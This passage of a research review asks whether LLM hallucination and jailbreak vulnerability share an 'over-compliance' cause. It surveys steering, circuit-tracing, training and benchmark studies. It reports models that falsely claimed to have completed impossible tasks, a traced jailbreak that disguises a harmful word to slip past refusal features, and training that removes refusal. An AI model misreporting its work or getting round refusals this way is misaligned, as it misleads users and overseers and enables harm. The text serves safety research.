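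Aaliyan also changed safety refusal and measured abstention, whereas Lim and colleagues changed abstention and measured safety refusal. Both results could be correct if abstention has its own mechanism as well as one it shares with safety refusal. Removing the safety-refusal direction would then leave abstention's own mechanism working, while suppressing a general tendency to withhold answers would break both behaviours. This would fit Son and colleagues' suggestion that abstention depends more on its own signals. *Abstention Direction* also found effects across behaviours, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it added and subtracted directions without removing them, so it does not show whether abstention also has its own mechanism.

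Some kinds of abstention may have little to do with safety refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* tested models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and coding tasks, some of them impossible. Before the models began to answer, their activations distinguished possible tasks from impossible ones, yet the models often attempted the impossible ones. The direction for recognising impossibility was nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction. Steering along the impossibility direction changed how often the models acknowledged that a task was impossible, while steering along random directions did not.

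A model that recognises it lacks the knowledge to answer but answers anyway resembles a jailbroken model that recognises harm but helps anyway. This resemblance does not imply a shared component, because the measured directions are almost unrelated.

### What the circuits suggest

Directions summarise many components at once, while circuit studies try to trace how particular features inside a model lead to an answer or a refusal.

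*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders to find features that track whether a name is familiar to a model. Some were active for familiar players, films, cities and songs, and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about familiar people, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about people who did not exist. The features came from the model as it was after initial training only. Later training seems to have taught the model to abstain based on a familiarity signal it already had.

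*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. The model declined by default because features for being unable to answer were active when a user asked a question. Features for known people or facts suppressed them, which let the model answer that Michael Jordan played basketball. When the model was asked about an invented name, the default features stayed active and it declined. When the researchers activated the "known" features for the invented name, the model made up an answer.

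The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. It probably recognised the researcher's name, which suppressed its default of declining, even though it did not know the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak in the same model. The attack disguised a dangerous word so that the model had to assemble it from parts. The model wrote out the parts without first representing the whole word, so the features that normally detect a harmful request did not stop it in time. Once it began to answer, features that promote grammatical, consistent text helped keep it going until the end of the sentence, after which it refused to continue.

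The hallucination began when a false signal of knowledge switched off the model's default of declining, whereas the jailbreak began because the signal of harm that should have triggered a refusal was missing at first. Making the model less likely to treat a familiar name as evidence of knowledge should reduce hallucinations of this kind, but it would not help the model recognise a disguised word.

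Both cases look more like errors of recognition than over-compliance. The model would probably have abstained if the researcher's name had been less familiar, and it refused the harmful request at the first natural break after the word appeared.

But these are only two cases from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In other jailbreaks, refusal fails at a later step. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Similarly, a model may represent a mathematics problem as impossible and still try to solve it. A shared component could matter most in failures like these, where the model detects a reason to decline but does not decline.

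Researchers could test whether weakness in a shared component causes both hallucination and jailbreaks by recording the activity of Lim and colleagues' abstention direction during ordinary guesses and successful jailbreaks, without steering the model. If the activity were unusually low in both, even though the model had detected the missing knowledge or the harm, this weakness would be a plausible cause of both failures. If it were low in only one, the component could still be a shared pathway, but its weakness would not explain both failures.

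## Training experiments on abstention, calibration and harmless data

Steering can force a model's activations into unusual states. Training changes the model itself, and developers use it to reduce hallucination. If over-compliance causes both hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, training a model to say "I don't know" should also make it harder to jailbreak, without making it decline more requests of every kind.

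### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Training could lower its stated confidence to 60%, but the 40 false answers would remain. To hallucinate less, the model also needs a rule for withholding answers, such as abstaining whenever its confidence is below 75%.

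Calibration alone does not make a model refuse harmful requests, but training a model to withhold answers when it is uncertain might also increase such refusals if both behaviors depend on one general tendency.

A simple way to teach a model to abstain is to ask it many questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned through fine-tuning generalises poorly across subjects and models, so it may not generalise to harmful requests either.

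### Training on a single unanswerable question

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, taught abstention with one question. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the first 16 minutes, but not the rate before. They trained three small Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each round of training has three steps:

- The model answers the question 32 times without any special instruction.
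- A frozen copy of the original model processes the same responses, with an added instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it is not.
- Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the copy's.

The quantity that training reduces is an average over all tokens in the responses. At each token it is:

loss = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

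Here p is the model's probability for a token and q is the copy's. Suppose that, just before assuming a missing rate, the model has a probability of 0.8 of continuing and 0.2 of stopping, while the copy has 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It would be 0 if their probabilities were the same.

Ten rounds of training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on 404 unanswerable questions from 47.0% to 86.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the payphone question and repeated the training, the abstention rate was 45.8%, so further training alone does not explain the change.

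Before this training, the model's reasoning already mentioned missing or conflicting information in 316 of the 404 cases, but the model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those 316. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. Probes fitted to the original model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about as well after training as before. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally when a problem has no solution but don't state it.

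Li and Gu's training greatly reduced how often the model answered unanswerable questions but hardly changed its ability to recognise them. The training therefore comes close to what a test of over-compliance needs.

They also gave the model 64 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones with similar wording. Refusals of the harmful requests rose from 93.8% to 98.4%, and the model refused none of the harmless ones before or after training. A common cause predicts this pattern, which is not a general increase in refusals. But the rise is three refusals, from 60 to 63. Even if no other responses changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

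The requests were also plain, and the model already refused nearly all of them. Li and Gu report no jailbreak attacks, and Son and colleagues used none. In Son and colleagues' Llama model, abstention training raised refusals of harmless prompts more than refusals of harmful ones.

Li and Gu conclude that abstention and safety refusal are separate. At the start of training, the cosine similarity between the gradient for the payphone question and a gradient for safety refusal was −0.03, so a small step towards abstention should have almost no immediate effect on refusal. The payphone gradient was not just noise, since its similarity with the gradient for a batch of other unanswerable questions was 0.81. However, these measurements cover only the start of training, and the effect on refusal could be different after ten rounds.

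### Teaching a harmful model to admit its limits

In a larger test, Kabir and Tiganj (2026, *Behind Harmful Compliance*) first made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B unsafe in three ways: removing the refusal direction from their weights, fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and using reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful compliance. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

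The models trained by reinforcement learning then began to claim they had completed tasks they had no means of doing, and to describe nonexistent things as real. Kabir and Tiganj gave them a second, short round of training that rewarded saying when they could not complete a request. The table shows how often each model accepted an invented entity as real and how often it complied with harmful requests.

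| Treatment | Llama, invented entities accepted | Llama, harmful compliance | Qwen, invented entities accepted | Qwen, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 23.3% | 60.8% | 23.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 12.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 98.3% | 46.0% | 96.8% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for harmful compliance | 97.0% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| Rewarded for harmful compliance, then for admitting limits | 2.0% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 73.6% |

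The first reward, which was for complying with harmful requests, also made both models fabricate information about things that do not exist. A general tendency to satisfy requests would explain this well, so the result is some of the best evidence for over-compliance.

The second reward separated the two failures. Llama's acceptance of invented entities fell from 97.0% to 2.0%, well below the original model's 16.0%, but Llama still complied with about three quarters of the harmful requests. Removing Llama's refusal direction separated them in the opposite way: harmful compliance more than tripled, while acceptance of invented entities fell slightly. In Qwen, removing the direction increased both.

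Over-compliance could still be the common cause if the second round taught only a narrow exception and left the general tendency intact. This is possible because the round used only 16 training prompts, about unavailable tools, impossible actions, false premises and vague questions. Even then, developers could teach a model to stop fabricating without making it safer, which is what matters in practice.

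Kabir and Tiganj did not test ordinary guesses, such as one about a stranger's birthday, or repeat the training with different random seeds. They checked general ability after the second round with multiple-choice tests, which would not show whether Llama had also begun to deny knowing about real things. Llama's compliance with harmful requests did not collapse, however, so it had not started to decline everything.

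A shared pathway could explain both these results and the seemingly conflicting ones of Lim and colleagues, who broke safety refusal by steering against abstention. Damaging a component that abstention and safety refusal both need would disable both, but teaching a model to react to invented names would not teach it to react to harm.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Mahmoud and colleagues instead studied training that weakened refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless common-sense questions, then repeated the training after adding harmful requests and answers equal to 10% of the data. The last row for each model shows the results of their method for protecting refusal.

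| Model and training data | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success | TruthfulQA (MC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 0.77% | 0.32% | 34.8 |
| Llama, harmless data | 9.23% | 9.90% | 34.6 |
| Llama, harmful examples added | 85.96% | 71.88% | 34.5 |
| Llama, harmful examples added, refusal protected | 4.04% | 1.92% | 37.8 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 0.19% | 1.28% | 47.3 |
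| Qwen, harmless data | 0.19% | 3.51% | 47.5 |
| Qwen, harmful examples added | 25.96% | 42.17% | 47.6 |
| Qwen, harmful examples added, refusal protected | 0.00% | 3.51% | 50.2 |

Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench rose more than a hundredfold when the training data included harmful examples, while its TruthfulQA MC1 score changed by two or three questions out of 817. Qwen's TruthfulQA score also stayed level as its refusals weakened.

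Harmless data alone raised Llama's attack success rate twelvefold, which shows how much a control trained on unrelated data matters.

The results were less clear with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With harmful examples in the data, LoRA lowered Qwen's MC1 score from 47.3 to 36.3 and raised its AdvBench attack success rate to 14.04%. Both measures got worse, as expected if hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability share a cause. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data made Qwen considerably less safe without lowering its MC1 score, so the loss of truthfulness probably comes from LoRA's effect on this model rather than from the loss of refusal.

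### Protecting refusal during training

Mahmoud and colleagues' protective method uses an autoencoder to split the output of attention heads into features. They identify the features most responsible for refusals of harmful prompts, and those most responsible for wrong answers to common-sense questions. They then discard any that appear in both groups and use the remaining refusal features to define a protected region of the model's activation space. At each training step, the method removes the part of the update that lies in this region:

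new update = old update − (part of the update in the refusal region)

The control protected 100 random features per layer instead of the refusal features. LoRA is the fairest baseline because the protective method builds on it. With harmful examples in the data, Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench was 55.19% with LoRA alone, 40.00% with random features protected and 4.04% with refusal features protected. For Qwen the rates were 14.04%, 12.88% and 0.00%. Restricting the updates in any way seems to help Llama somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from protecting the refusal features.

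The protected models scored about three points higher than the original models on MC1, a measure of truthfulness, but the gains are uncertain because each score has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. If truthfulness and refusal traded off, as Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results suggested, protecting refusal should have lowered the scores.

### What a multiple-choice score can miss

This dissociation is only as reliable as its measure of hallucination, MC1, which compares the correct option only with the listed wrong options. A model might assign a 2% probability to the correct answer, 1% or less to each listed wrong answer, and the rest to unlisted replies. It would pass but could still say something false in conversation.

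MC1 also gives no credit for abstaining. TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, so a model could start inventing books and people without any change in its score.

Kabir and Tiganj's results show that this can happen. When they rewarded Qwen for harmful compliance, the share of invented entities it accepted rose from 60.8% to 98.8%, but its TruthfulQA score only fell from 62.9 to 60.0. They don't specify the version of the test, but it was probably MC2, another multiple-choice measure, because Mahmoud and colleagues report almost the same MC2 score, 63.0, for the original model. Llama's score fell further, from 55.0 to 45.0, so the test does detect some of these changes.

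Kabir and Tiganj's models that learned from harmful answers accepted nearly every invented entity. Mahmoud and colleagues' data also included harmful answers, so their least safe models may also have hallucinated far more than their scores suggest. The tables show that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still rank common misconceptions as it did before, but they don't show whether it guesses more.

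### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this training makes models less likely to abstain. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scored better on average than abstaining, as it does on most benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before training and on 8% afterwards.

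As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and would solve it with probability s if it were answerable. The average rewards are:

reward for abstaining = u

reward for answering = (1 − u) × s

If s is 0.7, abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing once u is above about 0.41. When the model is sure that a problem has an answer, u is 0, and guessing never has a lower expected reward than abstaining, however hard the problem is. The reward therefore trains a model to spot faulty questions but not to admit when it can't answer a sound one.

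After training with this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. Its accuracy on grade-school maths was 85%, compared with 90% under the standard reward. It also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9%, although it had trained only on maths. The 99% figure may overstate how well the training generalised, because all the answerable test sets were mathematical or scientific. Shi and colleagues did not check whether the model would still answer ordinary factual questions, so it may have learned to abstain on almost anything that wasn't maths.

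Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar decline in abstention across a much wider range of questions, including false premises, missing context and matters of opinion. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. The researchers also tested a third model family, Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The first two stages generally improved abstention, but the last, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reduced it.

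Allowing the two reasoning models to reason for longer raised their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, as Li and Gu's did before training. Neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested harmful requests.

### Whether reasoning training also weakens refusal

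If over-compliance were the common cause, training that makes a model less willing to abstain should also make it less willing to refuse. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that such training need not have this effect. They tested models on five sets of unsafe instructions and found that reinforcement learning on maths and code can improve reasoning while maintaining or even improving safety. One of the models they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose abstention collapsed in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

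Together the studies suggest that maths training weakens abstention but does not affect safety refusal. The two teams used different maths problems and may have trained for different lengths of time, so confirming this would require measuring both behaviours in the same trained model.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety survives. In simplified form, the best policy under this kind of training follows the rule:

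new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

β controls how strongly the training holds a model to its original behaviour. Imagine a maths problem on which a model abstains 20% of the time, answers correctly 40% and wrongly 40%. If the exponential triples the weight of correct answers, the weights become 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, and abstention falls to 0.2/1.8, or about 11%. All these responses are harmless, so safety stays the same. A harmful request earns no maths reward whatever the model says, so its responses to such requests should not change.

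The same argument fails for abstention. An unanswerable problem has no correct answer to reward, so by this rule training on ordinary maths should not change how a model responds to it, but Shi and colleagues found large changes. Real models generalise from the problems they train on, and the theory does not explain why a habit of answering should spread to unanswerable questions but not to harmful ones. Perhaps an unanswerable maths problem looks much more like the training data than a harmful request does.

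Most of Cho and colleagues' instructions are direct requests for harmful content, so jailbreaks could give a different result. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that long written reasoning gives attackers more to exploit, and recommends rewarding well-judged abstention as well as correct answers.

### Training reasoning models to resist jailbreaks

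Developers can also reward safety directly. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that safety-focused reasoning training raised the share of attacks in the WildJailbreak set that one model resisted from 84% to 100%. Training can evidently make a reasoning model very hard to jailbreak, at least with a known set of attacks, although a model that refused everything would also score 100%.

The effect of such training on abstention probably depends on how it rewards responses to harmless prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes separate rewards for safe responses to harmful prompts and for completing the task on harmless ones, the latter partly to stop the model from refusing too much. If the second reward treated "I don't know" as a failure to help, training could make the model refuse more harmful requests but abstain less on questions it can't answer.

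Abstention and robustness to jailbreaks would then move in opposite directions because of the two rewards, not because of a conflict inside the model. Adding unanswerable questions to the harmless prompts and rewarding abstention on them might remove this trade-off. The evidence so far doesn't show that one has to fall when the other rises.

### When bad traits spread together

Some training makes a model's output both more false and more harmful without making the model more compliant. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) reports that training data chosen to bring out one bad trait can shift hallucination, sycophancy and malice together. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents a character trait, computed by contrasting responses that show the trait with ones that don't.

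How researchers obtain those responses affects what the vectors represent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) builds vectors for the same three traits by contrasting a model prompted to be an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant with the same model prompted to be a helpful one. A model told to hallucinate makes things up on instruction, which is different from guessing a birthday because it lacks the date.

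Subtracting the same helpful-assistant average from every trait's average can also make the vectors look related. If a and b are the average activations for two unrelated traits, and n is the average for the helpful assistant, the vectors are a − n and b − n. When a, b and n have equal lengths and are at right angles, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain −n. Training that only moved a model away from its usual helpful manner would then register as a shift towards both traits, so researchers need to check such shifts against what the model writes.

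Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on incorrect answers has the same effect. This appears to support a common cause, because false statements in the training data lead to harmful behaviour.

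But the harmful behaviour in these experiments differs from compliance with a jailbreak. In tests of emergent misalignment, researchers typically ask ordinary questions and look for malicious answers that nobody requested. In jailbreak tests, they ask for something harmful and check whether the model provides it. A model might give malicious answers in the first kind of test but refuse harmful requests in the second, or the reverse.

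*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained to answer every query and had no refusal training. Training this model on incorrect answers made it highly misaligned, much as it did a version with safety training. Before this training, the model was not malicious in general and scored only 7% on the misalignment test, because of a few narrow problems. Betley and colleagues, who introduced the term "emergent misalignment" in 2025, also reported that their misaligned models behaved differently from jailbroken models that accept harmful requests.

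Kabir and Tiganj's results fit this distinction. After reinforcement learning for harmful compliance, their Qwen and Llama models still judged harmful requests to be against policy and said that a safe assistant should refuse them. When a prompt asked the models to reflect on safety before responding, their average harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and from 5.00 to 2.70 for Llama. Qwen, at least, could still refuse when given this prompt, even though it had learned to comply.

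## Whether the two failure rates move together across models and sizes

Training experiments change one model at a time, but researchers can also compare many finished models. If models differ in over-compliance, and over-compliance causes much of both failures, the models that hallucinate most should also be the easiest to jailbreak. The comparison depends on how researchers score the responses, which is difficult because a jailbroken model can also hallucinate.

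### Jailbreaks that give wrong answers

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, found that judges often count responses as successful jailbreaks even when they would be useless to an attacker. In one example, a model answered a question about a dangerous procedure with a specific figure that contradicted an expert's reference answer. A judge that checks for refusal phrases still counted the response as a success.

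Mei and colleagues call such outputs hallucinations, but they use the word broadly to cover false instructions, garbled text, responses that drift to another subject, and responses that argue against the harmful request.

The BabyBLUE benchmark adds several checks to the classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of jailbreak attacks. BabyBLUE first checks whether the response is coherent. Then, depending on the request, it runs the model's code in a sandbox, compares the model's factual claims with experts' answers, or measures how toxic the text is. To test the automated judges, human experts reviewed 200 responses and considered 90 of them harmful.

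| Judge | Responses labelled harmful | Wrongly labelled harmful | Harmful responses missed | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90 | – | – | 45.0% |
| Keyword matching | 95 | 55 | 50 | 47.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 40 | 20 | 55.0% |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 11 | 22 | 39.5% |

More than a third of the successes counted by the HarmBench classifier were false alarms, compared with 14% for BabyBLUE. But BabyBLUE missed 22 harmful responses, so its overall success rate was too low. Keyword matching came closest to the experts' overall rate only because its many false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. Half of the responses came from a dataset that Mei and colleagues designed to be hard to judge, so all three automatic judges may be more accurate on ordinary requests.

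Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already found that common judges overstated success compared with human judgement. They gave a reason for it: jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. Their own scoring method rewards useful answers. As Nguyen and colleagues set it out, the formula is:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

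Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. A response rated 5 and 4 scores 0.875. Neither rating measures truth directly, so an invented answer can score highly if the judge lacks the knowledge to detect that it is invented.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss of accuracy with questions whose answers are known, including grade-school maths. The researchers instructed a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to refuse such questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. For the attacks that worked, they calculated:

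jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in its original state and 60% when jailbroken, the tax, or relative loss of accuracy, is one third. Both failures then occur in the same response, since the model gives help it should have withheld and gets the answer wrong. But the attack causes both failures to occur together, so a high tax would not show that the model was already prone to both.

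### How scoring can create or hide a correlation

Two hypothetical models each try to help with half of all attacks. The stronger model's harmful answers are accurate 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the weaker model's. The weaker model also misreads another 20% of the attacks and writes something irrelevant.

Keyword matching gives the weaker model a jailbreak success rate of 70% and the stronger one 50%, so the model that hallucinates more looks easier to jailbreak. Given the same responses, a judge that discards irrelevant text gives both models 50%. If the judge also checks the facts, the rates are 20% for the weaker model and 40% for the stronger one, which reverses the sign of the correlation.

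Mei and colleagues' results for two sizes of Llama-2 show a small effect of this kind. Under the HarmBench classifier, the success rate averaged over seven attacks and the plain request was 22.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 19.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Under BabyBLUE, the rates were 8.9% and 8.8%. The larger model's apparent advantage came from responses that BabyBLUE rejected, although a gap this small could be chance.

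Rankings of models may depend less on the judge than rankings of attacks do. Nguyen and colleagues' three judges differed sharply on which attack worked best. But averaged over all eight attacks, each judge's results rank Vicuna as the easiest model to jailbreak, Qwen3 next and Llama 2 as the hardest. The size of the gaps still varied by judge. The average success rate against Qwen3 was 1.2 times the rate against Llama 2 under the fine-tuned classifier and 2.3 times under the language-model judge.

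The choice of factual benchmark can also reverse a comparison. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 76.4% of questions that models had to answer from memory, and Claude Opus 4.5 only 30.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 does better on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which, unlike this measure, gives credit for abstaining. Its rate is 58%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Mr Branding (2025), a blog that reposted the AA-Omniscience results.

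*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks better than other developers' models. Of these two models, Anthropic's is less truthful when judged by accuracy but more truthful when judged by hallucination rate.

### Size and general capability

*HarmBench* (2024) tested 33 models against 18 attack methods and found that robustness to jailbreaks was independent of model size. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many correlated highly with both capability and training compute. The two findings are compatible if jailbreak resistance is one of the safety measures that don't correlate this way.

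Newer results agree with *HarmBench*. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an R² of 0.097 between capability benchmarks and jailbreak resistance. Capability therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (a correlation of about 0.31). The institute jailbroke every system it tested, but the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models in six months. Davies attributes such gains to investment in engineering rather than greater intelligence.

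Berenstein also found no meaningful correlation between size and jailbreak resistance. Less capable models resisted encoded requests better, probably because they could not decode them, as Wei and colleagues had seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the same post also lists encoded attacks among the areas where more capable models are safer, so the finding about encoded requests is uncertain.

Factual accuracy depends more on capability. Berenstein found that a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes in head-to-head comparisons, strongly predicted its resistance to hallucination. But the rating was almost unrelated to whether the model would challenge a false claim in the user's prompt, which was one part of the test. Berenstein suggests that users may prefer models that don't contradict them. If so, training models on user preferences would reward the kind of agreement that the over-compliance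 hypothesis describes, even as the models learned more facts.

The internal experiments give no reason to expect a stronger link in larger models. Scaling the H-Neurons affected compliance slightly less in larger models, and the effect of ITI showed no steady trend across three sizes of Llama-2. If capability improves factual accuracy a lot and jailbreak resistance only a little, hallucination could become much rarer as models grow while jailbreaks remain about as easy.

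### Knowing more and guessing less

A larger model can usually answer more questions correctly, but it does not always abstain more often on those it cannot. In Mr Branding's list, larger Claude models more readily gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, with hallucination rates of 26% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest in the family, 48% for Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for Opus 4.5, the largest.

Tests with false premises gave the opposite result. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that Haiku 4.5 rejected false premises honestly 56.7% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and the larger Mythos Preview 80.0%. If one tendency to comply controlled both guessing and accepting false premises, the model that guessed least should also have accepted the fewest false premises. Knowledge may explain the difference, because a model can reject a premise only if it has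 some reason to think the premise is false.

Another comparison shows how much abstention matters among models with similar knowledge. CodingFleet, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 55.3% accuracy and a rate of 50%. The share of all questions that each model answered falsely is roughly:

GPT-5.5: 0.43 × 0.86 ≈ 37%

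Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.447 × 0.50 ≈ 22%

GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly but also gave many more false answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a similar difference between developers in November 2025. Anthropic led the overall index because of a low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to higher accuracy.

Size does not prevent a model from abstaining. A commenter on Hacker News quotes a hallucination rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. But on a multilingual test of obscure facts, Mythos Preview answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If all its other answers were correct, it answered wrongly instead of abstaining on only about 18% of the questions it did not get right. The difference must come largely from training.

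### Seventeen models on one benchmark

Phare, a benchmark from the company Giskard, tests the same models for hallucination and harmful content in English, French and Spanish (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). The hallucination module includes factual questions, false claims to debunk and tasks in which a user leaves out information that a software tool needs. In the harmful-content module, users describe risky behaviour, such as extreme dieting, and often sound proud of it. A safe reply expresses concern, suggests an alternative or declines to advise.

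These prompts are not jailbreaks. They are still relevant, because encouraging the behaviour would be a form of over-compliance.

Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for 17 models as of July 2025. The rank correlation between their hallucination and harmful-content scores is 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With 17 models, a correlation this high would rarely occur by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked second on both measures, while GPT-4o mini ranked fifteenth on hallucination and last on harmful content.

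This comparison supports a common cause better than any other comparison across models, but it depends heavily on a few models. Claude models take three of the top four places in both rankings. Without them, the correlation among the remaining 14 models falls to 0.41, which is not statistically significant. The three Claude models are not independent cases, because models from one developer share data and training methods.

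The choice of judges may also have raised the correlation. Le Jeune and colleagues scored the responses with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also among the models they tested. All three rank in the top seven on both measures. If judges give higher scores to answers that resemble their own, that alone would raise these models' scores on both modules. Without these three models, the correlation falls to 0.46, which is again not significant.

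The two modules also overlap in what they test, since both include users who confidently state a mistaken or dangerous view. A more confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting a false claim, by up to 15%. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect sycophancy, and that part may not extend to guesses about obscure facts or to jailbreaks.

Giskard's results suggest that this pattern does not extend to jailbreaks. In July 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash both ranked in the top six for avoiding hallucination and for avoiding harmful content. When Giskard later added a jailbreak module, every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half of the attacks, with the lowest at 27%. All of Anthropic's models resisted more than 75%. Google's models could evidently respond well to a user who described harmful behaviour openly and still give in to a disguised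 request.

### Six models on two benchmarks

Phare's later report describes jailbreak results by developer, not by model. Two other benchmarks both cover six leading models from 2025 and can be combined to compare individual models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives safety scores on the HarmBench requests, with 1 as the best possible score. The hallucination rates are from AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues reported GPT-5's rate at its high reasoning setting, and the other rates are from Mr Branding's list.

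| Model | Hallucination rate | HarmBench safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.65 |

The rank correlation between hallucination and unsafe responses is only 0.14. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these figures can't rule out a real link. The main exceptions to a positive link are GPT-5, which had the best safety score despite a high hallucination rate, and Grok 4, which had the worst safety score but the second-lowest hallucination rate.

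Blanket refusal probably does not explain the differences in safety, because all six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The correlation also depends on the settings researchers use to run the models. Mr Branding lists GPT-5.1 twice, at 51% with high reasoning and at 89% with no setting named. If a different setting lowered GPT-5's rate from 81% to 51%, the correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.43.

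Even a reliable correlation would not identify over-compliance as its source, because general capability could contribute to both kinds of resistance. If capability were the only link between them, the expected correlation would be a product:

r(hallucination resistance, jailbreak resistance) = r(capability, hallucination resistance) × r(capability, jailbreak resistance)

If the correlation between capability and resistance to hallucination were 0.8, then with Davies's figure of about 0.31 for jailbreaks, capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.31 ≈ 0.25 between the two failure rates. To support over-compliance as a common cause, researchers would have to find a correlation that remained among models of equal capability.

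### Current models and their safeguards

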